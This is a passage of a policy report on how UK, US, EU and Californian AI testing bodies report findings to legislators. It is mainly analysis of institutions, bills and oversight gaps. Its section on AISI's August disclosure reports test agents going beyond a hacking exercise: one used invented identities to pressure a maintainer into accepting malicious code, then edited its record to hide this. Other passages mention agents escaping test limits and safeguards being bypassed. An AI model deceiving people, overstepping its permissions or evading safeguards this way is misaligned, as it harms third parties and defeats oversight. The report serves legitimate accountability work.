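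Later events weakened the claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. From 2002 Congress told GAO to develop its own technology assessments, and in 2019 GAO opened a science office that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. The complaint that OTA was slow was fairer, but it applies to GAO too. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House tried to do so in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money.

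### Asking GAO about AI

On 18 February 2026 Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, and Jay Obernolte, who chairs its research subcommittee, asked GAO to review the federal and state laws that govern AI. The review is meant to inform future legislation, according to the committee's *SST Leaders Request GAO Review of Federal and State AI Regulations*. Their letter covers laws written for AI and older laws that might apply to it (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, 2026). They did not ask GAO to check whether companies' claims about their models are true, so a CAISI engineer whose test result contradicted such a claim would have no obvious reason to offer it.

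GAO does not appear to have published the review by the end of November. Obernolte drafted *The Great American AI Act* (Obernolte, 2026) without waiting for it. The draft bill, dated 2 June, includes sections on state AI laws and outside audits of AI developers, as well as another study for GAO.

Audits often take longer than that. The IRIS report took 17 months. In 2024, a Senate committee called for a review of the Pentagon's responsible use of AI, and GAO published the review, *Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, highlighted its finding that the office responsible had filled only three of its ten posts. That finding was still useful after two years, but a test result might not be, because at the rate AISI measured, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would double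 almost five times during such an audit.

An official cannot order an audit. GAO runs a hotline for reports of waste and abuse but usually passes them to the agency's inspector general. GAO starts a small share of its work on its own initiative, and for the rest a member of Congress has to know enough to ask. Congress could solve this problem by requiring GAO by law to review CAISI's findings every year. GAO would give this review the highest priority and publish it without the delay of up to 30 days that members can impose on reports they request.

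The reviewers would also need technical knowledge. GAO plans to hire AI experts under its strategy for 2027 to 2032, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026). Meanwhile, Congress lost other investigators in December 2024, when the House Appropriations Committee wound down its investigative staff, which had produced thousands of reports since 1943. America Labs (2026) and other groups wrote to the committee about the staff's records.

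None of these bodies tests frontier models itself. GAO's new experts could check whether CAISI's methods were sound and whether its records supported its conclusions. If a developer never gave CAISI the model, the experts would have no test records to check.

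## How the UK AI Security Institute's findings reach Parliament

Like CAISI, AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and it has had plenty. In April 2026 Narayan told the Commons that the institute had tested more than 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that its findings had led to changes before release. But MPs seldom hear about those findings from the people who made them. They usually rely on AISI's publications, companies' system cards or ministers' statements.

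### An institute without a law behind it

The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced its current name at a security conference in Munich in February 2025. Ten days later, he wrote to tell Onwurah, the science committee's chair, about the change (Kyle, 2025).

The July 2026 reorganisation closed the science department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. On 30 November AISI's website still described the institute as part of the science department. The MPs who have pressed AISI hardest sit on the business committee, but a different committee, which deals mostly with the civil service and the constitution, normally examines the Cabinet Office.

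Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are AISI's directors. In September, Jade Leung became vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her taskforce role brings AISI's results close to the Prime Minister, in a team that also exists to promote AI.

In 2025 AISI said it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its current budget is harder to establish because the £500 million in the 2026 Budget also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

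For most of AISI's existence, governments have considered giving it legal powers, or at least a legal basis. In a 2024 statement carried by Wired-Gov, the science committee asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing. The new government agreed in January 2025 that AI needed its own legislation. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* reports that the government promised to put AISI on a "statutory footing", though the aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. That October, a peer asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier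 AI safety.

### What AISI sees and what it publishes

Companies give AISI access that they give almost nobody else. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers prototypes of its safeguards before deployment. Anthropic credits the testers with finding an attack that led it to restructure those safeguards.

AISI can also switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, to measure what the model could do for someone who had got past them. Tests with the filters on measure how well the filters work.

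AISI does not appear to have released its access agreements with companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies see drafts or can block the publication of results. In a 2024 statement of its approach, AISI said that it would publish a selection of its results, hold back proprietary and security-sensitive information, and not declare any model safe. Its first results, published in May 2024, identified five models only by colour, so an MP could learn that simple tricks got round the safeguards of all five but not which companies had made them.

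Some of this secrecy protects the public, because a detailed account of a successful attack would help criminals repeat it. Once the company has fixed the fault, that is no longer a reason to hide the model's name.

When AISI tests a model before release, the developer often reports the results in the model's system card. The developer decides how much space AISI's findings get and what appears beside them. AISI can also publish its own account, but if it does not, the card may be the only public record.

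### A dispute that a tester could have settled

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, used system cards to question a minister, Narayan, on 8 July 2026. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) lists Narayan and two other ministers as the witnesses. Maynard began by saying that AISI was not testing any of the big companies' models because it could not compel access. Narayan corrected him, saying that AISI had evaluated all the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that no other country outside the US had such access.

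Maynard then said that AISI had been unable to verify that the final configuration for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective. He said it had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a "compressed testing window". Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models. He pointed out that its evaluations appeared in the companies' cards, and offered to send the committee more detail.

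Both men could have been right. AISI can test a model thoroughly and still not see the final version of its safeguards, because a company may change them shortly before release. Someone who had worked on the tests could have briefly explained what AISI had checked and what it hadn't had time to check, but nobody from AISI was on the panel.

Narayan also represented the government as a minister at another 2026 session, answering a committee's questions about AI shortly after a trip to India, according to UK Parliament's transcript. At an earlier inquiry in 2023, UK Parliament lists the witnesses as Emran Mian, a senior official at the science department, and Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's adviser on that year's AI safety summit.

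Ministers often describe AISI's access to models but say little about its results. Narayan told the Commons how many models AISI had tested. In a Lords debate in June, a minister said that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. To learn what AISI found, a member has to ask narrower questions, such as which safeguards AISI got past and whether it tested the repaired version.

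### The August disclosure

AISI's most detailed public account of named models in 2026 came from a test that went wrong. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August, according to Noqta (2026).

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on a simulated network that staff gave to AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and took action against real people or organisations.

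In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

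AISI's totals allow a breakdown by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The table does not support telling Parliament that Mythos 5 misbehaves one time in five. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because some agents reused what another had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going outside it. But agents also went too far in some runs where they had the right instructions, so the faulty prompt was not the whole cause. AISI said that it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour was in other conditions.

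That kind of uncertainty is hard to convey to a committee. In the same month, the Royal Statistical Society (2026) told the minister for AI that the UK's ability to evaluate AI had fallen behind its regulatory framework. It listed communicating uncertainty among the areas that needed statisticians.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" in the incident. AISI acknowledged that it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. An organisation reporting its own accident has a reason to emphasise the models' strange behaviour over its own mistakes. AISI said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, which could show whether AISI's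 account did this.

### What the companies and Parliament did with it

According to Noqta, OpenAI published a parallel disclosure, which suggests that the company knew AISI's report was coming. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during other tests. It judged that the models had been reckless but found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. The assessment did not cover AISI's case, in which the agent had invented people and tidied up its record, so a legislator who read only Anthropic's account would have missed the clearest evidence of deception.

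Parliament was on its summer break when AISI published its disclosure. In a House of Commons letter to Narayan on 4 September, Onwurah asked about a different incident, in which OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She asked whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate but did not mention AISI's own incident. Narayan covered both incidents in his statement three days later, nearly five weeks after AISI's disclosure. Any MP could have read the disclosure in the meantime, and *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) had reported it in the trade press on 6 August.

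In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British law. It also warned in the summary that AI agents had "broken out of test environments". That matches Onwurah's account of the OpenAI incident, but AISI's agents used an internet connection that staff had deliberately left open. Stronger containment of test systems would have helped against the first kind of incident, but preventing the second requires legal rules on when testers may give an agent internet access with its filters off. Those rules would have to apply to AISI too.

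### The committee's letter of 7 September

On the day of Narayan's statement, Byrne wrote to de Zoete to complain that the Business and Trade Committee could not get a meeting with AISI (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). He said the committee had asked for one in July, and that the request "went unconfirmed until this week". AISI had then proposed a date in the recess for the party conferences, when members would be away. Byrne called the meeting central to the committee's inquiry into AI and the workforce. He asked for a date in a sitting week and an answer by 15 September, and sent Narayan a copy.

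AISI does not appear to have published a reply. On 22 September the committee announced that it had invited AISI to the October hearing, and de Zoete gave evidence there on 13 October, about three months after the original request.

There are innocent explanations for the delay. In the same few weeks, AISI changed departments, came under new political leadership and had to investigate its own security incident. Nothing in Byrne's letter shows that a minister or a company wanted to keep the institute away from MPs. Still, another technical body answered a committee faster that summer. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) records a letter about frontier AI dated 25 June, and the National Cyber Security Centre (2026) replied on 16 July. Writing a letter is easier than arranging a meeting, though, and MPs outside the committee could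 not read either letter until 2 September.

The programme for 13 October also lists Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. He appeared two hours before de Zoete, as co-founder of Resolution. Having left AISI, he was free to recommend a law, but he still could not reveal what companies had told the institute in confidence.

Commenting on the hearing the next day, Byrne mentioned one thing that senior officials had said, that the government had still not decided how or when it would act. This was useful to know, but it was an answer about policy that the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary could have given without AISI present.

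### The model that AISI did not receive

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of partners on 1 September. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model beforehand, though comparable American organisations had received it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

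In July, Narayan argued that AISI's skill had won the UK its access, and that any move to legal powers had to be judged against that success. Eight weeks later, a decision by Anthropic had made his description out of date. MPs learned of the decision from a newspaper. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, then asked the Prime Minister about it in the Commons. If the government had adopted the science committee's 2024 proposal, ministers would have had to name Anthropic themselves.

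There is no public evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, although the timing could suggest it, because AISI had attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 only four weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out. According to TNW, British officials thought the company was falling into line with the Trump administration. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes UK fears that Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier models. Whatever the reason, AISI's directors now know that a company can stop sharing a model without saying why, and this may affect whether they name a model in the future.

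### Whether AISI contradicts companies in public

AISI does not appear to have said publicly that a named company's safety claim was false. The August report named two models, but AISI had tested them with filters off, in configurations that the public could not buy. The report therefore did not contradict any claim about the products on sale, as AISI explained. On GPT-5.5, Maynard said in evidence that AISI could not confirm that the final version was effective, not that AISI had found it ineffective.

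AISI has been blunter about the industry as a whole. In August 2026, MLex reported AISI's argument that developers and policymakers risk underestimating models if they rely on evaluations that use less computing power. An agent with more computing power can try more approaches, so it may fail a task in a short test that it would complete in a longer one. A company could therefore mislead a legislator about what its model can do, even if it ran the short test honestly and published the result.

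The institute's directors went further in their November letter to the Prime Minister, writing that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This conflicts with any developer's assurance that they will be. The directors also wrote that they were "highly uncertain" whether AI would outpace human control, and Burnham quoted those words to the Liaison Committee. He also sent the committee his own letter on AI, which the government lists as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

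### What closeness buys and what it costs

The argument for AISI working closely with AI companies is that it learns things it otherwise could not. No outsider could have tested Anthropic's unfinished safeguards or switched off the filters on Mythos 5. Companies fix faults more readily when they hear about them early and in private, and each fix protects people even if MPs never learn of it. Narayan told the committee in July that, as far as he knew, no country outside the US had obtained models before release by passing a law. He added that Britain could not stop capable models coming out of China.

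The lack of public detail mainly harms Parliament. A legislator who hears only that AISI has tested 30 models cannot judge whether voluntary testing is working. Outsiders also cannot tell how often AISI has softened or withheld a finding to protect its access. It may never have done so, but AISI has no easy way to prove that while the access agreements stay private.

Legal powers would help AISI get access, since a developer could no longer leave it out of a release without breaking the law, but they would not guarantee candour. The FDA had all the power it needed over Biogen, yet it wrote a joint document with the company that put the FDA's own statisticians' objections in an appendix. AISI would also need to publish its own reading of the evidence, separately from the developer's card.

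Some of this needs no legislation. The government could publish the terms of AISI's access, with security details removed. AISI could also keep a public list of when it received each model, when the company released it, and whether AISI had tested the final safeguards. For models already on the market, the list would reveal no trade secrets. It would have settled the argument between Maynard and Narayan, and MPs would have seen the gap in the entry for Mythos 5.1 on the day the model was released.

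## How US and EU AI testing bodies report to legislators

AISI has at least published results for named American models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. The last evaluation devoted to an American model in NIST's list of CAISI news appears to be a joint one with AISI from 2024, when CAISI had a different name. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations, and no law appears to have required CAISI to send them to Congress instead.

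The EU and California have written some reporting duties into law, and two American bills would create more. Few of these duties would help a legislator check a particular company's claim.

### CAISI in 2026

The Biden administration founded the centre as the US AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include testing models and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, but not informing Congress.

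In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department took details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation.

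On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would keep testing models for the government's own use.

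Fall resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, though a Democratic congressman later cited press reports that the White House had forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent head within weeks.

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still had no permanent director on 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials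 who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the news agency that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because its findings had carried little weight when it worked further from the president. Transformer reports that CAISI tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the model offline, but that the test seems to have had little effect on the decision.

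The new arrangement could make it harder for Congress to get findings. The director of NIST needs Senate confirmation and regularly testifies to committees, but presidents of both parties have refused to let their close advisers testify. Courts also protect advice to a president from disclosure more than they protect an agency's technical reports. How much harder it becomes depends largely on which White House office receives the findings. The national cyber director and the president's science adviser also need Senate confirmation, so committees have more leverage over them than over a chief of staff.

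### The case for silence

The reported reason for the halt was concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Criminals could learn an attack from a detailed report, and even a bare score could help them choose which model to use.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, replied in a letter of 26 June that openness also helps defenders, because published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the administration's work on securing computer systems and wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to work together.

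Testers can often satisfy both sides by publishing how often a model succeeded and keeping the method secret. CAISI did roughly this in July, during the supposed pause, when it published hacking results for a Chinese model without instructions for the attacks. The danger of misuse is therefore a good reason to edit reports, but a weak reason to withhold all of them. It is an even weaker reason to withhold reports on political bias tests, which contain nothing a hacker could use.

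### What stopped and what continued

NIST's list shows that the Associated Press was too broad when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". In July the centre released a 21-page evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It later published an item on the model's successor, GLM-5.3, and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. It is also inviting comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how far AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

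CAISI and AISI also published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. In the other, they attacked a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

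| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The models that reached step 28.5 in the table were American, but the testers had switched off their safeguards, which are on in the versions on sale. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table therefore does not show that American models are more dangerous than Kimi K3. The simulated network also had no defenders, so completing the exercise does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and based them on a small set of tests.

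This work took only a week, and it usefully shows that a government body can tell legislators something about a model before the developer releases the weights publicly. But the written results do not name the American models in the comparison, so a senator could not have used them to check a particular American company's claim. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names American models, but only for comparison. It found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old.

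The halt seems to have removed less than the headlines suggested, partly because CAISI's earlier reports under that name had also been mainly about Chinese models. It did remove information on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda or censor their answers, according to press reports that Khanna cited. Nobody outside the government can tell what else CAISI would have published, or why some evaluations still appeared. The White House may have exempted Chinese models or relaxed the instruction.

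For American models, legislators have to rely on what companies release. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI discovered and none from CAISI. A US senator who wants to know what government testers found in an American model may therefore have to read a company's account of what a British institute found. CAISI may have found nothing that AISI missed, or the companies may have left its findings out. CAISI's test records would show which, but they are not public.

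The rules for government testing are also hard to see. CBS News reported that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The government released 132 pages of records after a freedom of information lawsuit, but Marcus (2026) thought they revealed very little, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, a committee cannot tell how demanding the test was when a company says it "passed government testing".

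### Two letters from Congress

Budd sent his letter to Cairncross, who had reportedly helped give the instruction, and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He asked no questions, set no deadline, and left the White House to decide how much publication was possible.

Khanna's letter of 13 August was sharper. He is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and he wrote to Lutnick. In the text published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he asked for answers to four questions by 1 September:

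- What justified the directors' departures, the removal of the testing agreements from the website and the block on publishing evaluations?
- How would the department respond to the weaknesses in Kimi K3 and prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models?
- How would it measure the risks of Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent director?
- Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

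Khanna pointed out that the president's own AI plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study censorship in Chinese models and publish the results "as appropriate". This was a clever way to hold the administration to its own policy, but the wording let officials decide that publication was no longer appropriate. A presidential plan also binds an agency only as long as the president wants it to.

Neither letter appears to have received a public reply. Budd belonged to the president's party and made a polite request, while Khanna was in the minority and could not issue a subpoena. Neither lawmaker asked for the unpublished evaluations themselves, and Khanna's questions about risk concerned Chinese models. A committee that wanted to check American companies' claims could have asked for a list of every evaluation CAISI had finished since 2 June, showing the model, the date and whether the result contradicted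 the developer's public statements. The department could still have refused, but it would have been refusing a specific request.

### Whether classified briefings fill the gap

The June order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to measure models' hacking abilities through a classified process. According to Senator Budd's office, the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Congress could still ask for a briefing. By law, the executive must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, although officials could argue that testing an American company's product is not an intelligence activity.

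It is not publicly known whether any committee has received such a briefing. If one did, its members would learn things too dangerous to publish, such as which power companies' systems a model could break into, and could use that knowledge when voting on a bill.

Lawmakers could not easily use classified test results to question a company. Suppose a developer told a public hearing that its model could not attack a power station, but the NSA had privately told the chair the opposite. The chair could not reveal the NSA's result without breaking the chamber's rules on secrets, and outside experts could not check it. Intelligence briefings also go mostly to the intelligence committees, while the science and commerce committees write much of the law on AI. Staff, unlike members, need security clearance, and they are usually the ones who have time to compare a test result with a company's document.

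A briefing could fill more of the gap if the agencies also prepared an unclassified page that named the model, described the company's claim, and stated whether the tests supported it. The intelligence agencies already write unclassified summaries of their yearly assessment of threats to the US.

### What two American bills would require

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has led two attempts to establish CAISI in law. The 16 June text of the narrower one, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would rename the centre again and authorise $20 million a year for it. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

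Under the bill, the commerce secretary would report every year to the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee. The report would have to cover the centre's budget and goals, competition with foreign countries, staff shortages and emerging AI capabilities that affect national security. It would not have to list the models the centre had tested, describe the results or disclose whether a developer disagreed with them.

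Publication would also be at the director's discretion. The secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, but the bill gives no similar right to send them to Congress. Transformer argues that a legal basis would protect the centre from a hostile administration. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but this bill would not have prevented the June instruction.

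The bill's confidentiality rules could also stop the centre from publishing its own test results. The centre would need a developer's agreement to make public any information the developer had provided, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. A company might argue that a test result counts as such information because the centre needed the company's model to obtain it. Congress could fix this by stating that the centre's own results are not the company's information. The bill would exempt developers' information from freedom of information requests, but freedom of information law expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold anything from Congress. A committee could therefore still ask to see the information in private.

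Obernolte wrote the broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Under it, the centre's director, rather than the secretary, would write the yearly report to the two committees. The director would also license the outside auditors of AI developers, recommend new laws to Congress based on the audits, and regularly publish summaries of their combined findings, with redactions for trade secrets and security. This would give lawmakers more information than the narrower bill, but a combined summary could still leave out which company had failed. As in the narrower bill, the secretary would appoint the director, who would have no protection from dismissal.

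The draft would also require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and bar them from knowingly giving a false impression of its catastrophic risks. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An engineer's test result could be the best evidence that a statement was false. But a developer might cite the draft's confidentiality clause, which is like the other bill's, to keep results from voluntary testing out of the case.

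On 25 June the House science committee approved the narrower bill by 29 votes to none. Members added topics for the centre to study, such as AI systems that do AI research. None of the amendments described in the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* concerned publication or the director's independence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

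Neither bill appears to have become law by the end of November. The broader draft had stalled by the summer without being formally introduced, mainly because it would have overridden more state laws than most Democrats would accept. In September, some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

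Democrats won both chambers in the November election and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The committee's Democrats supported the narrower bill, so a new version would start with support from both parties. But Democrats may prefer their own plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee has proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks. From January, the new chairs will also be able to subpoena CAISI's records without waiting for any bill.

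### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that CAISI lacks. The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

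Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the office. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many large developers have signed a code of practice under which they send the office a detailed safety report on each of their riskiest models. Engineers at the office can compare these reports with what the companies tell the public, but members of the European Parliament usually cannot, because the full reports are confidential.

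The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which the Commission's rules limit to 60 members. Members may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer.

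The alert is an unusually strong way for experts to disagree with a company, because nobody in the Commission has to approve it first. But it goes to the AI Office, and the Commission decides whether to act on it. Before using its powers, the Commission must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states' governments. The Act does not require anyone to publish the alert or send it to the European Parliament. A member of a national parliament could therefore ask a minister about an alert that the European Parliament had not been told about.

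The Act requires reports to the European Parliament about the law itself, not about individual models. Each year the Commission must tell the Parliament whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI need changing. By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and a year later on the Act as a whole. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay the rules on high-risk uses and give the office more AI systems to supervise. The proposal did not include a duty to send the Parliament alerts or test results.

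Members of the European Parliament can still put written questions to the Commission, and two of Parliament's committees run a working group on how the Commission enforces the AI Act. Under a 2010 agreement with Parliament, the Commission can also share confidential information with selected members under secure conditions. A good first question would be how many qualified alerts the AI Office has received and what it did about each one, since the Commission could answer without revealing trade secrets.

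### California's yearly summaries

California passed a law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the largest must also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Employees who work on such risks can report dangers to the state's attorney general, among others, and the law protects them from retaliation.

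From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the California legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Both must combine the information and remove names, so legislators will be able to use them to check claims about the whole industry, but not whether a particular company told the truth. For example, if a trade body said that voluntary safeguards had prevented every serious incident, a report of 12 incidents would contradict it.

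The law also lets both offices send legislators individual reports, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. These reports could be more useful than the yearly summary, but sending them is optional. Neither office has to test any models, so both depend on what developers and employees tell them.

### Which duties would survive an executive that wants silence

The table assumes that whoever runs the government wants to keep an unwelcome finding from legislators.

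| Duty | Who reports to whom | Must it include results for a named model? | How to keep the finding quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, June text | Commerce secretary to two committees of Congress | No | Leave it out of the report |
| Great American AI Act, draft | CAISI's director to the same committees | No | Leave it out, or replace the director |
| EU AI Act, qualified alert | Scientific panel to the AI Office | Yes, the facts behind the alert | Do not tell the European Parliament |
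| SB 53 | Two state offices to the California legislature | No | Combine it with others, as the law requires |

California's reporting duty is the hardest for a president to stop, because state officials write the reports. A governor who wanted to suppress them would have influence over only one of the two offices involved, because the attorney general is elected separately. However, Congress could override the state law, and Obernolte and Trahan's draft might do so.

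The European panel's independence would ensure that the AI Office heard unwelcome opinions. An alert would also be hard to keep secret for long once 27 governments knew about it, but legislators should not have to depend on a leak to learn of one.

Congress has already given other officials stronger reporting duties. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the tax agency, sends two reports a year directly to Congress. The law bars the agency's head, the treasury secretary and the president's budget office from reviewing them first, which prevents the kind of clearance that changed Hansen's testimony. When an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the agency's head must pass the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments but not change it.

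A law for CAISI could combine the two. The centre would send both committees every completed evaluation of a frontier model within a fixed number of days, without prior review. The secretary and the developer could each attach a reply. The committees would keep the technical details confidential and decide what to publish. While testing is voluntary, developers might respond by sharing fewer models. Congress would have to decide whether to accept this serious drawback or make testing compulsory.

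Such a duty would still depend on the person who runs the centre. Inspectors general had a legal right to report to Congress when Trump dismissed many of them in 2025, and Burns lasted four days. Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. A fixed delivery date would depend less on the director's courage. If an evaluation were late, the committees would notice and could ask the secretary why.

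## What experiments show about how lawmakers use evidence

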